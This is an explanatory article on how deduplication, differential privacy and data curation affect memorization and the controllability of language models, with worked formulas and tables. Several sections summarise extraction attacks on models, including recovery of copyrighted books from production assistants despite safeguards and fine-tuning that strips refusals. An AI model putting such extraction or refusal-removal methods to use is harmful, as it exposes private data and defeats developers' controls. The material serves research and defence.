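# Tradeoffs between privacy-preserving training and the controllability of language models

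## What privacy-preserving training is and what controllability means

Privacy-preserving training is a set of methods for training a language model so that it retains less of the particular text it learned from. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in ways that give some training passages a much higher probability than comparable text the model never saw. Researchers call this memorization, and they call it extraction when someone gets the model to output such a passage. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes an extraction attack that recovered a person's full name, address and phone number from the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

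Controllability is how far developers can determine what a model knows and does, and how well that control lasts through later changes to the model. It is related to privacy because both depend on what training stores in the weights.

Developers have three main ways to limit what a model retains. Deduplication removes repeated text from the training corpus. Differential privacy (DP) sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of training. Curation means selecting, filtering or writing text for quality or subject, and the resulting corpus is often much smaller than a general web crawl.

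The effect of these methods depends heavily on how often something occurs in the training data. For example, a web crawl might contain a private person's phone number on one page, the same poem on 500 pages, and 50,000 pages about a technical subject such as virology, each worded differently.

### How text becomes weights

A language model processes text as tokens, which are characters, words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the long first stage, its task is to predict each token from the ones before it. For a passage of T tokens, the loss that training drives down is

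loss = −(1/T) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where P is the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next.

Some tokenizers split numbers into single digits. With such a tokenizer, a model that has learned nothing about our phone number gives each digit a probability of about one in ten, so the loss is about 2.3 per digit and the chance of producing all ten digits is one in ten billion. If training raises the probability of each digit to 0.99, the loss per digit falls to 0.01 and the model will produce the whole number about 90% of the time. Learning a stranger's phone number lowers the loss in the same way as learning to spell.

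Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of passages and computes a gradient for each one, which is the direction of weight change that would reduce the loss on that passage fastest. It then averages the gradients and moves the weights slightly in that direction. In one pass through the corpus, the page with the phone number supplies one gradient, the poem supplies 500 nearly identical ones, and the virology pages supply 50,000. The virology gradients vary with the wording of each page, but they share a part that comes from the virology itself, and this part builds up.

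Pretraining takes most of the text and most of the time. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented a complete modern pipeline in *Olmo 3*. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering ("midtraining"), and then on long documents. For the 32-billion-parameter model, these stages took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 processors. The later stages, which turn a predictor of web text into an assistant, took about nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings. Anyone who wants to know how a different pretraining method affects the finished assistant has to repeat the pretraining, which is probably one reason such comparisons are rare.

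Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. It usually keeps the same kind of loss as pretraining but applies it to pairs of a prompt and a desired answer, and counts only the answer's tokens. It can update every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the low-rank adapter, which trains far fewer numbers. The method freezes the pretrained weights and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to each weight matrix W₀ being adapted, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA. It trains only B and A. B starts at zero, so at first the adapter changes nothing. In GPT-3, a 12,288-by-12,288 weight matrix holds about 151 million numbers, while the two thin matrices at rank 4 hold about 98,000. By adapting only some of the weight matrices, Hu and colleagues shrank the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

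An adapter leaves the pretrained weights whole underneath. Subtract BA and the original model is back, along with any phone number it had memorized.

### How developers teach a model to refuse

Safety fine-tuning is the part of this later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and follow rules of conduct. In the simplest version, supervised fine-tuning, people or other models write good answers, including refusals, and the model trains on them as above.

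Good answers are laborious to write, and it is often easier to say which of two is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that. The model produces two answers to a prompt and a person marks one as preferred. From many such choices developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, on the assumption that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

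exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

They then train the language model to maximize its answers' scores minus a penalty for differing from the model they started with. A constant, β, sets the weight of the penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets to the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution to the RLHF problem. The best model gives each answer a probability proportional to

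(probability under the starting model) × exp(r/β).

Rearranging this relation gives the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities, plus a term that cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. Developers can therefore train directly on the comparisons. Each training step makes the preferred answer (such as a refusal) more probable and the rejected one (such as the harmful instructions) less probable. The step is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly.

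The solution multiplies the probabilities of the starting model, so an answer that the starting model would almost never give stays improbable unless its reward is very large. Training only approximates this optimum in practice, but the optimum fits Rafailov and colleagues' description of preference training as a way to select desired behaviour from a model's very wide knowledge and abilities. They give the example of a misconception that half the population holds, which developers want the model to be aware of but not to assert half the time. Rathi and Radford (2026) similarly argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that pretraining gives a model its capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and later training brings them out in usable form. If they are right, anything that alters pretraining also alters the capabilities that safety fine-tuning has to work with.

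### What each method changes

Deduplication changes the data. It finds exact or near-exact repeats and removes them, after which training proceeds as usual.

Differential privacy (DP) changes how training updates the model's weights. The standard algorithm, DP-SGD, limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum, so that no single example can change the weights much. The training data can stay the same. Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained with DP from the start, used the same pretraining mixture as the ordinary Gemma 2 models.

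Curation changes which data a model is trained on, and developers often do it for reasons that have little to do with privacy. In its public summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content, OpenAI lists quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering together, and separately mentions filtering to reduce personal information. The separation makes sense because a well-written page with a phone number at the bottom easily passes a quality filter. Curation protects privacy only if it removes personal text or reduces the model's exposure to it.

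| Method | Phone number (1 page) | Poem (500 pages) | Technical subject (50,000 pages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | No effect, as there is no second copy | Most copies go, one stays | Little effect, as the wording differs |
| DP, with one short sequence as the record | Strong protection | Much weaker protection | The model still learns it, though less well |
| Selection for quality | Stays if the page is good | Probably stays | Stays, perhaps with more weight |
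| Removal of personal text | Goes, if the filter recognizes it | Stays | Stays |
| Filtering by subject | Stays | Stays | Mostly goes |

People most often misread the DP row. In *VaultGemma*, which announces the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain what its guarantee means when the record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a fact occurs in a single sequence, the model essentially does not know it, because its answers are statistically similar to those of a model that never trained on that sequence. If many sequences bear on the fact, the model can generally provide it. The phone number is an example of the first case and virology of the second. DP is designed to allow the second case, since a model could learn nothing from a method that hid everything common to many records. Strong protection for the phone number therefore gives no assurance that the model lacks dangerous knowledge of virology.

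The poem is an intermediate case. *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), the model's technical report, notes that the training mixture could include a document up to seven times, and that the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records. Five hundred copies of a poem therefore count as 500 records, each allowed a small influence on the model. Combining the methods helps here, because deduplicating first leaves one copy, which then gets the same protection as the phone number.

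Even the phone number is safe only if it appears on just one page. Brown and colleagues object that DP assumes private information has clear boundaries, but people share it with each other. Deleting all of one person's messages from a corpus may still leave a friend's reply that repeats what she told him. Deduplication won't remove the repetition either if the friend uses different words.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested how repetition and wording affect memorization. They inserted invented biographies, book passages and other texts into a training corpus, assigning each at random to appear between 0 and 256 times, and trained models of one and eight billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. With the number of copies held fixed, the models memorized less from the larger corpus on nearly every task. Memorization therefore depended on a text's frequency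 relative to the whole corpus, so a page kept when a corpus is cut to one-fifth of its size may be at greater risk of memorization than before. Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies and could still recover the personal details, so removing repeated wording does not remove a fact that is repeated in different words.

Developers sometimes apply DP only at fine-tuning, which protects the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining data. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues point out that calling the resulting model "private" can create a false sense of security.

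### Three questions about control

"Control" covers several things that a model can have separately, and it helps to ask about each.

Developers would always like to be able to keep the phone number out of a model, but whether they want to keep out virology depends on how they release it. A company that serves its model over the internet can monitor requests and block some of them. Publishing the weights removes that control, so a company that does so may prefer that the model never learn the most hazardous parts of virology. Filtering the pretraining data can do a good deal to prevent that learning, though *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.

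*Does later safety fine-tuning work?* A developer may want a model to discuss the poem and identify its author but decline to recite the whole text, or to explain how vaccines work but refuse to help make a virus more infectious. In both cases, the model must recognize what sort of request it has received. Keeping knowledge out of the model does not settle whether fine-tuning works, because a model without the knowledge may still comply and give a confident, wrong answer.

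*Does the effect last through further training?* A small amount of further training can remove refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on just 100 harmless examples. The models then complied with many harmful requests, while their performance on ordinary knowledge questions fell much less. A few safety examples restored the refusals. Guo and colleagues infer that the model's internal representation of harmful content had survived, but its link to refusal had broken. Such a model does well on the second question and badly on the third. Tamper resistance is how much further training a model can undergo before a removed or suppressed ability returns.

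### Why privacy and control might conflict

A model that retains less of its training data may be safer to release, but it may also be worse at recognizing requests it should refuse. It has fewer phone numbers to leak, and if the developers also filtered out the hazardous parts of virology, an attacker has less of that material to recover. However, if safety fine-tuning works by selecting among things the model already represents, a model that represents virology poorly might not recognize that an oddly worded question is about making a pathogen spread.

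This is a hypothesis, and the early evidence is mixed. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean text plus a growing share of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. The models with more 4chan text were better at detecting toxic language. They also produced more of it by default, but up to a point they were less toxic than the others after the researchers steered them away from it. Rathi and Radford found the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts when they filtered medical content out of pretraining data. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. The two results need not contradict each other, because toxicity is a way of talking, while medicine is a body of knowledge.

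Neither experiment used DP. A direct test would give the same safety fine-tuning to two models that differ only in whether pretraining was private, then compare their refusals before and after further training. A model can refuse to give out phone numbers without having memorized any, so forgetting a page that contains one should not make the model harder to control. Any loss of control would probably come from DP's effect on the rest of what the model learns. Sinha and McKenna put VaultGemma's usefulness at about the level of non-private models from five years earlier, and a generally weaker model may also be worse at recognizing which requests to refuse.

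## How training text is extracted and memorization measured

Researchers cannot read memorized text, such as a phone number, directly from a model's weights. To find out whether deduplication or DP has reduced memorization, they test how the model responds to text from its training corpus, and most try to extract that text. Successful extraction, with the precautions described below, shows that the model memorized the passage, but a failed attempt does not rule out memorization, because no single prompt elicits everything a model has memorized. These tests also measure only whether a model reproduces wording, so a model that cannot recite any page about virology may still explain virology well.

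### The standard test

The most common test, discoverable extraction, requires the training text, so developers run it on their own models and outsiders run it on models whose corpus is public or partly known. The usual version has four steps.

1. Pick a passage of 100 tokens from the training corpus.
2. Split it into a prefix (the first 50 tokens) and a suffix (the last 50).
3. Prompt the model with the prefix alone and let it write 50 tokens. Most researchers use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt always gives the same output.
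4. Compare the output with the true suffix.

Repeating this for thousands of passages gives an extraction rate.

The strictest version of the last step counts only an identical suffix, so it misses near copies. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, had about a 78% chance of continuing one passage almost perfectly, but with a space after a dash where the book has none. They therefore count the fewest edits (tokens inserted, deleted or replaced) needed to turn the output into the true suffix, and accept up to five in 50 tokens.

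### From one attempt to many

Greedy decoding produces only one output per passage, so it can miss a passage that the model has memorized. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open research model. The true token was the most probable one at each of the first 36 positions in the suffix. At the 37th it was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding picked a different token and the output drifted away from the passage. If that token had been right, every later true token would again have been the most probable. When tokens were instead sampled at random according to their probabilities, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

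Probabilistic extraction measures this chance directly. The probability p of a suffix is the product of the probabilities of its 50 tokens, each given all the tokens before it. Researchers can compute it in one pass by feeding the model the whole passage and reading off the probability of each true token, without generating any text. If one sample reproduces the suffix with probability p, then n samples reproduce it at least once with probability

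1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n of them fail. Suppose p is 1%. The chance of at least one success is about 63% after 100 samples and about 95% after 300. A suffix with p = 1% is also less obscure to the model than it sounds. Over 50 tokens, it requires an average probability of about 0.91 per token.

The number of extraction attempts a passage should withstand depends on the text, so Hayes and colleagues do not specify one. Someone who wants a phone number can check each candidate by calling it, so one success in 300 attempts is enough. A company that serves its model over the internet can limit the number of attempts.

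The chance of generating a near copy is harder to calculate because it is the sum of the probabilities of all possible near copies. Replacing at most two of 50 tokens allows more than a trillion different suffixes. Cooper and colleagues reduce the computation with beam search, which builds continuations token by token and keeps only the most probable ones (here 20) at each step. They then add up the probabilities of the finished continuations within five edits of the true suffix. The search can miss some near copies, so the sum is a lower bound. They applied both kinds of test to OLMo 2 32B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3 with public training data, using passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in its corpus.

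| Share of passages extracted | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy output | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| At least a 0.1% chance per sample | 1.42% | 2.57% |

All four cells use the same model and passages, but the highest rate is about four times the lowest. Comparing a privately trained model with an ordinary one therefore requires the same test for both.

### Memorization or good prediction

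A model can also produce a passage correctly without having memorized it. Some phrases have only one likely continuation, and some prompts reveal the answer. As an extreme case, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, asked an instruction-following version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages included in the prompt. It repeated training text and unseen text equally well, so a researcher who tested only training text could have mistaken this copying for extraction.

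They found the same weakness in a published method that searches for a short prompt to produce a given quotation. The method worked on a famous line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the tested model's training had ended. The method's success is therefore not evidence that the model memorized the Gretzky line, though it may well have.

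Cooper and colleagues conclude that reproducing training text does not prove memorization without a matched comparison, which applies the same procedure to comparable text the model never saw. They made this comparison with OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated 2024, after the training data ends. The model continued each 50-token prompt by greedy decoding.

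| Length of suffix | Training passages reproduced | Unseen passages reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

With 10-token suffixes, the rate for unseen text was 24% of the rate for training text, so ordinary prediction could explain about a quarter of the apparent extraction. With 50-token suffixes, it could explain almost none. The 0.04% comes from a single passage, which turned out to overlap with the training data.

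If the test gives each passage a probability instead of a yes or no, researchers need a cut-off, which they can set using the unseen text. They first choose a false-alarm rate, for example 0.1%. With 5,000 unseen passages, the cut-off is then the fifth-highest probability among them, and a training passage counts as memorized only if the model gives it a higher probability. At about this setting, after subtracting the expected false alarms, 2.64% of the training passages counted as memorized when judged by 50-token suffixes and 1.06% when judged by 10-token suffixes, even though the shorter suffixes had produced far more raw matches.

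The 50-token convention suits ordinary prose but need not apply to all text. A phone number may be only ten tokens long, but a model is very unlikely to produce a particular one by chance. If a model gives a real number a probability of 1% and comparable invented numbers almost none, it has very probably memorized the real one.

Cooper and colleagues then applied the idea to whole books. They paired books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors. After removing quotations from older works, they set the cut-off for each older book at the highest probability of any 50-token suffix in the newer one. The cut-offs were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Passages above the cut-off covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, while *Killer Instinct* showed almost no memorization.

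Most of that memorized text would never appear in practice. A suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ samples for a 95% chance of appearing, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand samples per second. Exact extraction could reach only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* within 100,000 samples per passage. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the matched comparison and can be obtained in a realistic number of attempts. The rest of the memorized text, 56% of the book, may still matter for control because later training could make some of it more probable.

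### Membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a text was in the training set. The attacker already has the whole text, whereas in extraction the attacker has at most part of it and tries to recover the rest. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model on its patients' files, anyone who learns that a person's file was in the training set learns that the person was a patient there.

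Both attacks exploit a model's tendency to give higher probability to text it trained on than to other text. This difference is hard to isolate in large language models, which *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) attributes to the size of the training data and the overlap between text inside and outside it.

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) reviews the published results and explains why they are also hard to trust. When one benchmark took its seen and unseen text from the same source, most attacks did little better than guessing. Attacks did much better on benchmarks that used older text as seen and newer text as unseen, but a simple classifier that only counted words could separate the two almost perfectly without using the model.

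The matched comparison on Wikipedia also separated its passages by date, and Cooper and colleagues accept that their guarantee depends on how closely the two sets match. Older articles might be easier to predict for another reason, such as more pages elsewhere repeating their facts. This could explain part of the difference with 10-token suffixes, but it is a less likely explanation with 50-token suffixes, because a model rarely gets 50 tokens in a row right by general prediction.

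Differential privacy limits both membership inference and extraction. Al Sahili and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the passages most vulnerable to membership inference are not reliably the ones most at risk of extraction. In their experiments, they generated a set of candidate suffixes for each prefix and used membership tests to pick out the true one. Most of the tests did about as well as choosing the most probable candidate.

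### What makes extraction more likely

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. The best-known attempt to explain which passages can be extracted is *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). It tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to six billion parameters on the Pile, their public training corpus. The sample deliberately included many repeated passages, so the percentages are much higher than a random sample would give, but the trends are clear.

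Each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. The share also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data, over a range from two copies to about 900. Passages with only a few copies were rarely extracted. Longer prompts also extracted more passages. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when prompted with 50 tokens and 65% when prompted with 450.

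Carlini and colleagues also ran an early form of matched comparison by giving the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on a different corpus. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, common phrases and repeated tokens, so good prediction could explain only a small part of the GPT-Neo result.

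These experiments used models that are small by today's standards and counted only exact matches. The 2026 work on near copies suggests that exact-match tests miss more memorized text as models grow. Cooper and colleagues ran their beam search on *The Great Gatsby* and found passages that passed the 0.1% threshold only if near copies counted. There were 76 such passages for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 1,606 for the 70-billion-parameter version. For four-fifths of the 1,606, the chance of an exact copy was zero under the decoding method they used.

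Text placed before a prompt can also affect whether a passage is extractable. This matters because deployed systems often put instructions or retrieved documents before a user's text. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) tested 50,000 web passages on three models, giving each prefix alone, after a related document and after an unrelated one. Some passages were extractable in all three conditions, and their number grew as the prefix became longer. Among borderline passages, adding a document made more of them unextractable than extractable, but it did reveal some that a test with the prefix alone would have missed. The cut-off for counting a passage as extractable was a probability of about one in nine million for a 32-token suffix, so many of the borderline passages would hardly ever appear in real use.

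All of these tests give the model a piece of the training text. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared such prompts with prompts that contain no training text. They used three open models that had not yet had safety fine-tuning and searched the training corpora for every output. The figures below are the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the corpus.

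| Prompt | Outputs with a long copied stretch |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentence close to the training data in subject | 1.4–2.8% |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

Prompting with ordinary sentences led to much less copying than prompting with training prefixes. The high figure without a prompt comes from Olmo 3, which mostly produced coding exercises and other code. Across the models, most of the text copied without a prompt was duplicated boilerplate, such as software licences and page templates, which is rarely private. Even training prefixes led to the true continuation in only 1.0–2.2% of outputs. Most of the copied stretches came from documents other than the one that supplied the prefix, and the standard test would not count them.

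### Text that a model withholds

Companies train their assistants not to recite copyrighted text and add filters to block it, but a model with these safeguards can still reproduce nearly all of a book it has memorized. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. Counting only long, nearly exact passages, they recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them, and all four companies have since released newer models.

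Meta published Llama 3.1 405B both before and after training it to be an assistant, so the two versions can be compared to see how that training affects memorization. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) measured the share of a book's words that the model's outputs matched. The share was as high as 92% for the original model and between 10.5% and 24.5% for the assistant version. After the assistant version was fine-tuned further on other text, the share rose to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The researchers conclude that alignment hides memorization but does not remove it.

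The percentages are in dispute. The score counts any match of five or more consecutive words, pooled over 100 outputs for each excerpt. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that five words are too few to rule out coincidence, when the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. A breakdown by Liu and colleagues gives this objection some support. In their largest set of experiments, 77% of the matched words were in matches of only five to nine words. Cooper, a co-author of four of the extraction studies above, also points out that the prompts summarized the passages and could therefore supply their wording. Nobody ran the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how high the score goes without memorization.

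However, Cooper accepts that the longest matches, some of them hundreds of words long, are genuine extraction, and that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce text it memorized earlier. The conclusion that alignment hides memorized text therefore does not depend on the disputed score.

It also fits the way developers train models to refuse, because preference training does not reward deleting a memorized passage. Even further training mostly in another language may leave much of the memorized text in place. One model that Barmina and colleagues tested was a copy of another, trained on 30 billion more tokens, two-thirds of them Danish and one-third from the original corpus. When given the same training prefixes, the copy produced a long stretch of the original corpus in 11.4% of its outputs, compared with 13.6% before the additional training.

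A developer can train a model to withhold a text by default, and this safeguard can last as long as the developer decides who may fine-tune the model. Developers who publish the weights give up that decision, so they have more reason to prevent memorization during pretraining. The simplest first step is to remove repeated text from the training data.

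## Deduplication and the memorization it leaves behind

Much of the text that deduplication removes comes from software that fills in page templates. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reported that C4, a cleaned web crawl of 360 million documents, contained one 61-word sentence about wedding decorations 61,036 times, although C4's makers had already removed identical paragraphs. The paper described one method for removing exact repeats and another for removing near copies.

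### Removing exact repeats

Comparing every passage in a corpus with every other would take far too long. A suffix array avoids this by sorting the corpus's suffixes, where a suffix is all the text from some position to the end of the corpus. In an extraction test, "suffix" instead means the second half of a test passage.

1. Join all the documents into one long sequence.
2. List the suffix that starts at each position.
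3. Sort the suffixes alphabetically.
4. Go down the list and compare each suffix with the next. If two neighbours begin with the same 50 tokens or more, the corpus contains that passage twice, and the software deletes one of the copies.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the sorting with the word "banana". Its suffixes in alphabetical order are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. The repeated string "ana" can be found because the two suffixes that begin with it, "ana" and "anana", are next to each other. The software stores only each suffix's starting position, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the corpus.

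Lee and colleagues chose a threshold of 50 tokens because people rarely write the same long passage independently. A phone number is much shorter than the threshold, so if one appears on 20 differently worded pages, deduplication leaves all 20 copies in the training data.

### Removing near copies

Exact matching also misses pages made from a template. C4 contained many flight advertisements that were identical except for the cities and months. MinHash finds such pages by estimating how much two documents overlap.

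Take two short notices, A and B:

- A: "the clinic opens at nine on Monday"
- B: "the clinic opens at nine on Friday"

Each notice splits into six overlapping word pairs, five of which appear in both notices. There are seven different pairs in total, so the overlap, known as the Jaccard index, is 5/7, or about 0.71. The notices therefore count as near copies at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.8.

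Calculating this for every two documents in a crawl would again take too long. MinHash instead gives each document a short signature. A hash function turns each word pair into an arbitrary number, always the same one for the same pair, and the signature keeps only the smallest number in the document. Here are three hash functions with made-up values:

| Word pair | Found in | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 |
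|---|---|---|---|---|
| the clinic | both | 52 | 17 | 80 |
| clinic opens | both | 31 | 64 | 25 |
| opens at | both | 8 | 90 | 47 |
| at nine | both | 77 | 38 | 12 |
| nine on | both | 45 | 71 | 66 |
| on Monday | A only | 60 | 5 | 93 |
| on Friday | B only | 29 | 83 | 34 |
| **Smallest in A** | | 8 | 5 | 12 |
| **Smallest in B** | | 8 | 17 | 12 |

The signatures agree in two of three places, which gives an estimate of 0.67. The method works because each of the seven pairs is equally likely to get the smallest number, and the signatures agree in a given place exactly when the pair with the smallest number is in both notices. The chance of agreement therefore equals the overlap, and more hash functions give a better estimate.

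Lee and colleagues used runs of five tokens and signatures of 9,000 numbers, which we can think of as 450 groups of 20. Two documents become candidates if all 20 numbers agree in at least one group. For documents with overlap s, the probability is

1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The chance that two documents are flagged as candidate duplicates is about 0.04% at an overlap of 0.5, 30% at 0.7 and 99.5% at 0.8. A slower check then finds the number of edits needed to turn one candidate into the other, and the pair counts as duplicates if that number is less than a fifth of the longer document's length.

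The method works better on long pages than on short ones. Changing one token can alter up to five of the five-token runs. Two 500-token pages that differ by one token would still have an overlap of 0.98, but the overlap between the two clinic notices would drop to 0.5, and both would almost certainly stay in the corpus.

Near-copy removal drops whole documents, and it removed 3% of those in C4 and 14% of those in RealNews, a corpus of news articles. Exact removal cuts out only repeated passages, even from pages that are otherwise unique, and it removed 7% of C4's tokens.

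### How much memorization falls

To measure the effect, Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on the original C4, one on C4 without near copies and one on C4 without exact repeats. Each model then generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. The table gives the share of generated tokens that were part of a stretch of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data.

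| Training corpus | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near copies removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Exact repeats removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Each method cut copying about tenfold after one pass. The count doesn't separate private text from advertisements and stock phrases, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction was in private text.

The researchers also prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of documents. When the document had near copies in C4, the model trained on the original corpus reproduced the continuation more than 40% of the time. The other two models reproduced it much less often, but still more often than for documents without copies, which suggests that some repetition remained after deduplication.

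Removing 3% of the documents prevents 90% of the copying because most of the copying comes from the small part of the corpus with many repeats. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated text from several models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often each training passage came up. A passage with ten copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one, whereas it would have appeared only ten times as often if output were proportional to the number of copies.

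Some of this steep rise may occur because heavily repeated text is often boilerplate, which is easy to predict anyway. Kandpal and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two models that Lee and colleagues had trained, drawing a million samples from each. The model trained on the original C4 produced 1,427,212 different training passages of 400 characters, and the model trained without exact repeats produced 68,090, about 21 times fewer.

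Deduplication protected less well against membership inference. Kandpal and colleagues scored three membership tests by the chance that they rank a copied passage above a newly written one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Deduplication lowered two scores from 0.76 and 0.86 to below 0.7. The third test, which compares the model's probabilities with another model's, fell only from 0.88 to 0.87. An attacker can still often recognize the passages a deduplicated model copies, although it rarely copies any.

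### Why some models improve less

Deduplication helped the Pythia models much less. These models come in versions trained on the ordinary Pile and on a deduplicated one. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, ran the standard extraction test on them with prefixes and suffixes of 32 tokens. The largest model trained on the ordinary Pile completed 1.62% of the sequences. The models trained on the deduplicated Pile memorized only slightly less.

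Biderman and colleagues suspect that the training schedule is responsible. The deduplicated models went through their corpus one and a half times, so half of the text appeared twice. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes roughly tripled how often a small model reproduced training text, whether that text appeared in the corpus once or many times. On C4, both deduplicated models also copied more during the second pass, which fits this explanation.

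The tenfold reduction was also measured on unprompted output, which probably overrepresents the most repeated text, and that is the text deduplication removes. Biderman and colleagues prompted with training sequences whether or not they had copies. The tenfold reduction is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker who already holds part of a document could extract.

### Text that was never repeated

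A private page with a phone number usually has no copies, so deduplication leaves it alone. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, developed a measure for this kind of text. The counterfactual memorization of a document x is

mem(x) = (accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (accuracy on x of models trained without x)

where accuracy is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly. If models that trained on a page get 90% of its tokens right and models that did not get 30% right, the score is 0.6. The page with the phone number should score high. A poem with 500 copies scores close to zero, because leaving out one copy makes almost no difference.

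To estimate the scores, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three corpora, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. About 100 models had trained on any given document and 300 had not. Unusual text, such as tables, passages in capital letters and pages in several languages, scored highest, followed by news reports of particular events. Pages made from templates scored very low.

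Removing near copies from C4 hardly changed the overall distribution of scores, and the most strongly memorized documents were mostly unaffected.

This result partly follows from the definition, which gives low scores to anything with many copies. The models also went through their data 60 times, far more than is usual in pretraining, so the scores overstate how much a normal model would memorize from a single page. But the experiment still identifies what deduplication leaves in place. If deduplication reduces the poem to one copy, the poem's counterfactual score may rise, while the model becomes less likely to recite it.

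### Altered copies

Models also combine what they learn from copies that differ slightly. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much such copies contribute to memorization. They generated artificial passages of 100 tokens and gave each a 50% chance of being added to a training set, along with altered copies of it. After training four existing models further on this set, they ran membership tests on the original passages and calculated how many exact copies would have given the same result. If ten altered copies have the same effect as six exact ones, each altered copy counts as 0.6 of an exact copy.

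| Change to the copy | Weight compared with an exact copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted after every 20 | 0.70 |
| 10% of tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50% of tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |

The insertion figures come from one model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, while the replacement ranges cover all four models. In their summary, Shilov and colleagues give an altered copy a weight of up to 0.8, but that applies only to light changes.

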